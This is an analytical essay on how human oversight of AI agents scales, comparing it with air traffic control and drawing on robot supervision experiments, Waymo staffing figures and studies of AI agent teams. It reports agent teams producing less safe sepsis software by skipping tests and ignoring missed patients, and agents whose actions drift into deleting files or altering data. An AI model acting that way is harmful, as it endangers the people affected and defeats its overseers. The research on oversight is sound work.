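An overseer can usually pause an agent, but a controller can at most put an aircraft into a holding pattern, which burns fuel and takes up airspace. A late answer to the question about time zones delays the sales report but endangers nobody. A stopped agent also asks no further questions, which partly limits the overseer's workload. The 80% limit therefore matters less for safety with overseers than with controllers. Pausing is riskier when an agent is halfway through changing a database, or when customers depend on it.

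Agents also don't have to be handed from one overseer to another. Aircraft must pass through whatever airspace lies between them and their destination, so every centre has to hand off flights. An organisation can decide where one overseer's responsibility ends, and can usually keep a whole task under one overseer.

Organisations can also group agents by dependency, so that agents likely to interfere with each other have the same overseer. If this removed three quarters of the pairings between overseers in the example, sixteen overseers could manage about 201 agents instead of 128. With enough overseers, the total would still grow with the square root of their number. It would grow in proportion to the number of overseers only if the number of agents under other overseers that each agent could affect stopped growing.

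OpenAI's Symphony, a program that assigns tasks to agents automatically, applies some of these ideas. It reads a team's task board and makes sure an agent is working on every open task that isn't waiting for another, according to *Building Symphony*, an account by the engineer who wrote the program. Each task has its own workspace, so agents don't overwrite each other's files while they work, but some conflicting changes only surface when someone combines the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reports that some teams merged six times as many code changes in the first three weeks, though this count doesn't show how carefully people checked them.

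Perhaps the most important difference is that airspace has a fixed volume, and Welch's square-root law depends on that. A company that doubles its fleet of agents can put the new ones on new projects, which is more like opening a second airspace with its own controllers. Similar diminishing returns are therefore most likely when a growing fleet shares a single product, database or budget.

### Why they may be harder to oversee

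Air traffic controllers can see where all the aircraft are on a radar display, and they know exactly how far apart to keep them. Overseers of AI agents have no comparable display of how the agents' work depends on other agents' work. Two agents can edit different files and still rely on incompatible assumptions, and nobody may notice until weeks after both have finished. Overseers can therefore group agents only by the dependencies that someone knows about.

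Agents can also do a lot of damage between checks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists altered data, deleted files and misallocated resources among the possible consequences when an agent's actions drift from what its user wanted. Because agents act quickly and across many systems, a small mistake can spread through a workflow. Pausing the agent doesn't undo its earlier changes, and other overseers' agents may already have built on them.

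An agent's output takes much longer to check than an aircraft's position, which a controller can see at a glance. Hochstein reports estimates from Anthropic's study of how long employees would need to read a week of their own agents' output at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, and automated tests can check part of what engineers' agents produce. But checking takes longer than reading, because an overseer also has to judge whether the work is right.

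*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from interviews that people checked AI output less closely when they were short of time, and that some stayed active in long sessions without thinking about the content. One participant began checking properly again only after the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. An organisation could therefore raise the number of agents per person and see no sign of overload, because overseers had lowered their standards. Investigators can measure a loss of separation in air traffic control, but without a similar standard for agents, the number a person has running is only an upper bound on the number they are actually supervising.

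### Published comparisons with air traffic control

Caimito's *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (2026), a consultant's blog post, makes the comparison most directly, likening a developer with three agents to a controller watching three radar screens at once. Its author ran several coding agents in parallel and felt constantly on call, had a tight chest and slept poorly. The post recommends that companies follow air traffic control in using rotation, real breaks and a second person to share the work.

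The evidence is one person's experience, and the comparison isn't exact. A controller watches many aircraft on one screen, so three screens would be more like three sectors. The staffing point is still useful. At Maastricht's ratio of controllers on duty to controllers at a screen, sixteen overseer positions would need about 26 people. But breaks and rotation increase the people needed per position by about the same proportion for the first overseer as for the sixteenth, so they make oversight more expensive without causing diminishing returns.

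*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example of a general framework for human oversight. It describes teams that each handle one sector, supervisors who watch the overall flow, and controllers who are responsible for handing aircraft over safely. The technology in the example is a set of tools that help controllers, such as collision detection, and the aircraft do not represent AI agents. Neither publication covers how total capacity changes when a sector is split or another overseer joins.

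## Evidence from people who share the supervision of robots, vehicles and software agents

The calculation for one to sixteen overseers rests on invented figures. Replacing them would require an experiment that gives the same kind of agents to one person, then to two, four and more, and counts how many agents each group can supervise properly. The nearest substitutes are experiments in which pairs of people supervise simulated robots, staffing figures from robotaxi companies, and studies of teams made up entirely of AI agents. None of these measures how capacity changes as more people oversee AI agents, but some show what happened to total capacity when a second person joined, or suggest why it might not rise.

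### Two people and 24 robots

Around 2010, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University gave pairs of people 24 simulated robots and asked them to search for victims in an office building full of obstacles. The operators watched small pictures from the robots' cameras, selected a robot when a victim came into view, and marked the victim's position on a map. They also freed robots that got stuck. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who planned the routes of 12 robots were at or over their limit.

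The researchers compared two ways for two people to share 24 robots. With individual assignment, each person had 12 robots, much as a sector team has its own airspace. In a shared pool, both people could see and operate all 24. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) found that people with their own robots searched a somewhat larger area but found no more victims. In *Teams for Teams*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) added a version in which the robots planned their own routes, and described the effects of team organisation as "equivocal".

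In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien looked more closely at 30 pairs who shared a pool of robots. In 25 minutes, pairs who planned the routes themselves found an average of 12.3 victims, while pairs whose robots planned their own routes found 15.9, a gain of 29% with the same number of people. But when the robots planned the routes, victims also passed through a camera's view unmarked more often, about 70 times per session compared with 43. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) suggest that automated route planning may weaken operators' awareness of the situation.

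The pairs of operators chose for themselves how to divide the work. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, twelve split them into two groups, and seven did something in between. The joint pairs found more victims than those who split the robots (p = 0.012), but much of the difference could come from automation, because eight of the eleven joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the twelve split pairs. Joint pairs also found more victims per square metre searched in an analysis that took the automation into account, but better operators may have been more likely to choose joint control.

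Sharing also caused confusion. When operators shared a pool of robots, they later deleted nearly half of the marks they made, compared with about 16% when each person had their own robots.

The publications from 2010 and 2011 appear to describe the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other. More importantly, every team had two people, so the experiment can't show how much the second one added. Wang, Lewis and Chien mention that operators with self-navigating robots found about as many victims as single operators had in an earlier experiment. They don't make clear whether they mean per person, in which case the total doubled when the second operator brought another 12 robots, or per pair, in which case it didn't rise.

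### Robots divided like sectors

A later experiment, reported by Gao, Cummings and Solovey in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, used the same simulation and made the comparison with air traffic control explicit. Each of 24 pairs of people supervised a fleet of 24 robots that navigated by themselves. In "sector" teams, each person controlled 12 robots and saw video only from those 12. In "pool" teams, both people saw all the video and could take over any robot that the other wasn't using. Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions.

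Pool teams and sector teams found and missed similar numbers of victims, and made similar numbers of errors. Pool teams reported a lower workload, and the difference was clearest for the member of each pair with the higher workload. The gap in output between the two members was also larger in pool teams. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger operators were helping weaker ones, which sector teams could not do.

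Pooling should therefore have had the advantage that a centre loses when it splits a sector. But pool teams talked for an average of 178 seconds per session (12% of the session), compared with 53 seconds (4%) for sector teams. If talking had stopped both people from doing anything else, two operators sharing a pool would have had 1.76 times the working time of one operator, and two with separate robots would have had 1.93 times. The real loss was probably smaller, because people can watch a screen while they talk. Some of the talk was also useful, since pool teams that talked more made fewer errors.

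These figures suggest that two people lose little by having to coordinate when their robots work independently. They can't show how that loss would grow with a third or a tenth person, and neither this experiment nor the Pittsburgh one tested an operator working alone for comparison.

### Adding a second operator

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared one operator with two. Sixteen people working alone and 16 pairs searched a simulated area for explosives. In the simpler version of the task, they steered six robots through five buildings to find 12 bombs. In the harder version, they also had eight robots that swept the ground for 65 mines. Each pair had the same robots and search area as a person working alone. Partners could message each other but had no assigned roles.

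The table shows totals after 20 minutes. The figures for pairs are twice the averages per person that the researchers reported.

| Measure | One operator | Two operators together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, simpler version | 5.0 | 7.1 | +42% |
| Robots in active use, simpler version | 3.5 | 4.4 | +26% |
| Mines found, harder version | 28.0 | 30.5 | +9% |

The number of people doubled, but all three totals rose by far less. However, only eight people did the simpler version alone, and the difference in bombs found per person was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), so the experiment doesn't rule out that the second operator doubled the total number of bombs found.

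Whetten and colleagues blame the task rather than the operators. Extra robots helped little because there were only five buildings to search. Most of the mines were near the entrances, where a single operator soon found them, and the rest were scattered and hard to find. But pairs of operators still hadn't run out of work, since about two fifths of the bombs and more than half of the mines remained.

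The pairs also had time to spare. In the harder version, a simulated commander sent questions during the search, and each member of a pair answered 42% more of them than people working alone did. Pair members also reported 36% less mental activity and 27% less time pressure. The second person added capacity that the task couldn't use, much as a centre does when it opens an extra sector in moderate traffic.

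The experiment therefore measured the benefit of adding a person to a fixed fleet. An organisation that hires another overseer usually also wants to run more agents. To measure the benefit of adding both, the researchers would have had to give the pairs twice as many robots and twice as much ground to search.

Dividing the roles seemed to help. In many pairs, one person concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. Pairs whose members differed widely in how many mine-sweeping robots they used found many more mines (correlation 0.89). This isn't conclusive, because a large difference requires at least one member to use many of these robots, and that alone would help the pair find more mines.

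Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to test whether spare time improves performance. They compared one fully occupied operator running ten robots with two operators running five each, and assumed that communication reduced the pair's performance by 20%. The pair still did better, because the two operators could attend to robots before the robots' performance had dropped to the minimum.

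The model made this result likely. A robot needed attention for a tenth of the time, and its operator normally left it once it had reached a tenth of its best possible performance, so extra attention could improve its performance a lot. The 20% was also assumed, not measured. The simulation is still a useful warning against judging oversight by the number of agents per person, because ten neglected robots can achieve less than five well-supervised ones.

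### Robots that depend on each other

Robots that search separate rooms are an easy case, because an operator can attend to one without thinking about the others. Wang, Lewis and Chien cite an experiment in which people steered two robots that had to push a box together. Coordinating the two took all of an operator's attention.

They also cite a 2009 simulation by Mekdeci and Cummings, in which several operators supervised a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles such as drones. The difficulty rose steeply when the operators had to control interacting vehicles as a team. Someone who needs help from a colleague's vehicle has to find out who controls it, reach that person and agree on a plan. The time this takes varies, so it is hard to schedule and can leave people waiting. The simulation supports the idea that shared conflicts limit teams of overseers, but its results depend on how its designers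 modelled coordination, so it can't replace timing real crews.

Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023) tested a way to reduce such dependence in *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*. They gave each of 26 pairs of people a swarm of 20 simulated robots, with each person leading part of the swarm. Tasks appeared at random places and needed between 1 and 12 robots. In some trials, when a task needed more robots than one person had, the other could send some of theirs. In the rest, both people had to bring their robots to the same place.

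Being able to lend robots didn't necessarily raise the pairs' scores, so there is little sign that it let two people get more done. It did let them switch between working alone and together, and it reduced the distance the robots travelled, which the researchers used as a measure of energy. The participants found it useful. Here too, every team had two members.

### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

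Robotaxi companies supervise much larger fleets than any in these experiments. According to *Advice, not control* (February 2026), by Waymo, the largest American operator, about 70 human remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles are always parked or charging. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour an agent was on duty.

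These people answer requests from vehicles, which is a different job from air traffic control. They don't watch the vehicles continuously or drive them. A vehicle that encounters something unclear, such as an obstacle in its lane, sends a request to whichever qualified person is free. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, after which the person returns to a general pool. In most cases, the vehicle resolves the problem before anyone answers.

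This arrangement avoids most of the costs of splitting a sector. No vehicle is assigned to a particular person, so nobody has to hand it over. Two vehicles that need help in different cities do not affect each other, and nobody spends time on recurring checks.

A shared queue can even produce increasing returns. In the simple queue described earlier, suppose the average wait can be no longer than the average time it takes to answer a request. One person can then be busy only half the time, while two people who share a queue can each be busy 71% of the time, and ten can each be busy about 92%. Two would therefore answer 2.8 times as many requests as one, and ten would answer more than 18 times as many. If nobody could safely be busy more than 80% of the time, ten would still answer 16 times as many as one. Beyond ten people, the total grows roughly in proportion to the staff.

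Waymo's pool probably falls somewhat short of this ideal, because different requests need different qualifications. Only a specialised team in the United States deals with collisions and the emergency services, so free staff elsewhere can't take those cases. Pooling also depends on requests that someone can understand within seconds, and many questions from coding agents take longer.

It is harder to tell whether the number of vehicles per person has risen as fleets have grown. Waymo told Markey that requests grow more slowly than miles driven because its software has improved, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly, but it gave no earlier staffing figure or request rate. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had reached about 4,000 vehicles by October and that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's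 ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 people on duty, though Waymo presumably expects to need fewer.

Even a complete record of staff and vehicles wouldn't show how well oversight scales. If a fleet doubled while requests per mile halved, the same 70 people could support it. The number of vehicles per person would double, but only because each vehicle needed less help. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Because the work is changing, staffing figures from different years aren't directly comparable.

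Other companies disclosed less. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven companies and reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all of them refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a person overseeing 43 vehicles has a quiet shift or a very busy one.

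The ratio also doesn't measure how good the help is. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This incident alone doesn't show that staff were overloaded, but a company could raise its number of vehicles per person by accepting more mistakes of this kind.

Some ratios come from regulation instead of workload. The website Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, and have since loosened the rule. Such a rule reflects how cautious regulators want to be, so it isn't evidence that four vehicles would have been too many for one operator.

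### Reviewers who leave it to someone else

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on coding agents mostly cover how many agents each person runs or how long the agents work. They don't compare teams that have the same agents but different numbers of reviewers. If a company's developers each go from three agents to five and check the work as carefully as before, each person supervises more work, but this doesn't show how much another developer would add.

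Adding reviewers could help less than expected because each may assume that another will catch a problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The sector models have no close parallel to this effect. Suppose that one reviewer catches 80% of serious errors. Two who check independently, with the same care, would together catch 96%. If each relaxed because of the other and caught only 60%, together they would catch 84%. If each caught only 55%, the pair would catch about 80%, the same as one careful reviewer.

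In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found this pattern among AI agents. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance.

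Teams tended to choose a less safe balance than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

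Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete sepsis software, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the difference in scores was weaker in the news task.

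Adding reviews did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In one version, every programmer had its own reviewer, who had to approve the work before it was finished. In others, the programmers reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete software, with authority to change any part of it.

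People may not behave the same way, although diffusion of responsibility was first studied in people. Miyauchi and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that operators who share all their robots can suffer from it. An organisation with many overseers has good reason to make one person responsible for how the agents' work fits together. The experiment doesn't show how much supervision extra people would add, because it compared one agent with nine and tested no team sizes in between. A lower safety score didn't mean less work either, because teams that treated fewer patients also spent less.

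### Agents that share a budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) did vary team size in *Worse Together*. They compared AI agents that each acted for a different person but drew on the same resource with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. In one of their four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a list of jobs overnight. Together, the jobs needed more computing than the shared budget allowed, so someone had to decide which mattered most.

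With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. The coordinator achieved 64%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in all three setups, but their order was the same.

The share of agents that did anything at all was also lower in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, it fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The table converts these shares into numbers of agents.

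| Model | Active agents in a team of 4 | Active agents in a team of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With four times as many agents, the number that did anything rose by about a fifth for one model and fell for the other. That comes close to the decline that Hopkin feared for small sectors, but it happened because many agents never started, not because coordination overwhelmed them. The comparison is imperfect because teams of different sizes had different jobs and budgets.

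Paliskara and colleagues avoided the loss in smaller teams by adding a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and telling it to put the most valuable jobs first. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the single coordinator. The largest teams with a lead did not, but they still did better than those without one.

In another setting, 17 to 52 agents shared a clinic's full calendar, and each tried to book an urgent patient, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. With Opus 5, the teams succeeded for about 70% of urgent patients, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Clearer instructions, such as to always book the patient before ending the call, raised the teams' success to 95%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from unclear instructions about what each agent was allowed to do, rather than from the number of agents.

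Human overseers could easily end up in the same position. Suppose several people each run agents for their own project on a shared computing budget. Each overseer sees their own deadlines, and nobody has the job of cancelling the least important work. Hiring another overseer adds more demands on the budget but still leaves nobody to rank them. Letting one person decide what to cancel might help more than giving everyone more time to talk.

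But neither study of AI agents tests the situation that leads organisations to hire a second overseer, which is having more work than one can handle. A single agent could take in all the requests or build all the software by itself, but one person can't check the work of 60 coding agents. The single agent's advantage resembles that of one control team in a quiet sector, where a second team would only add coordination.
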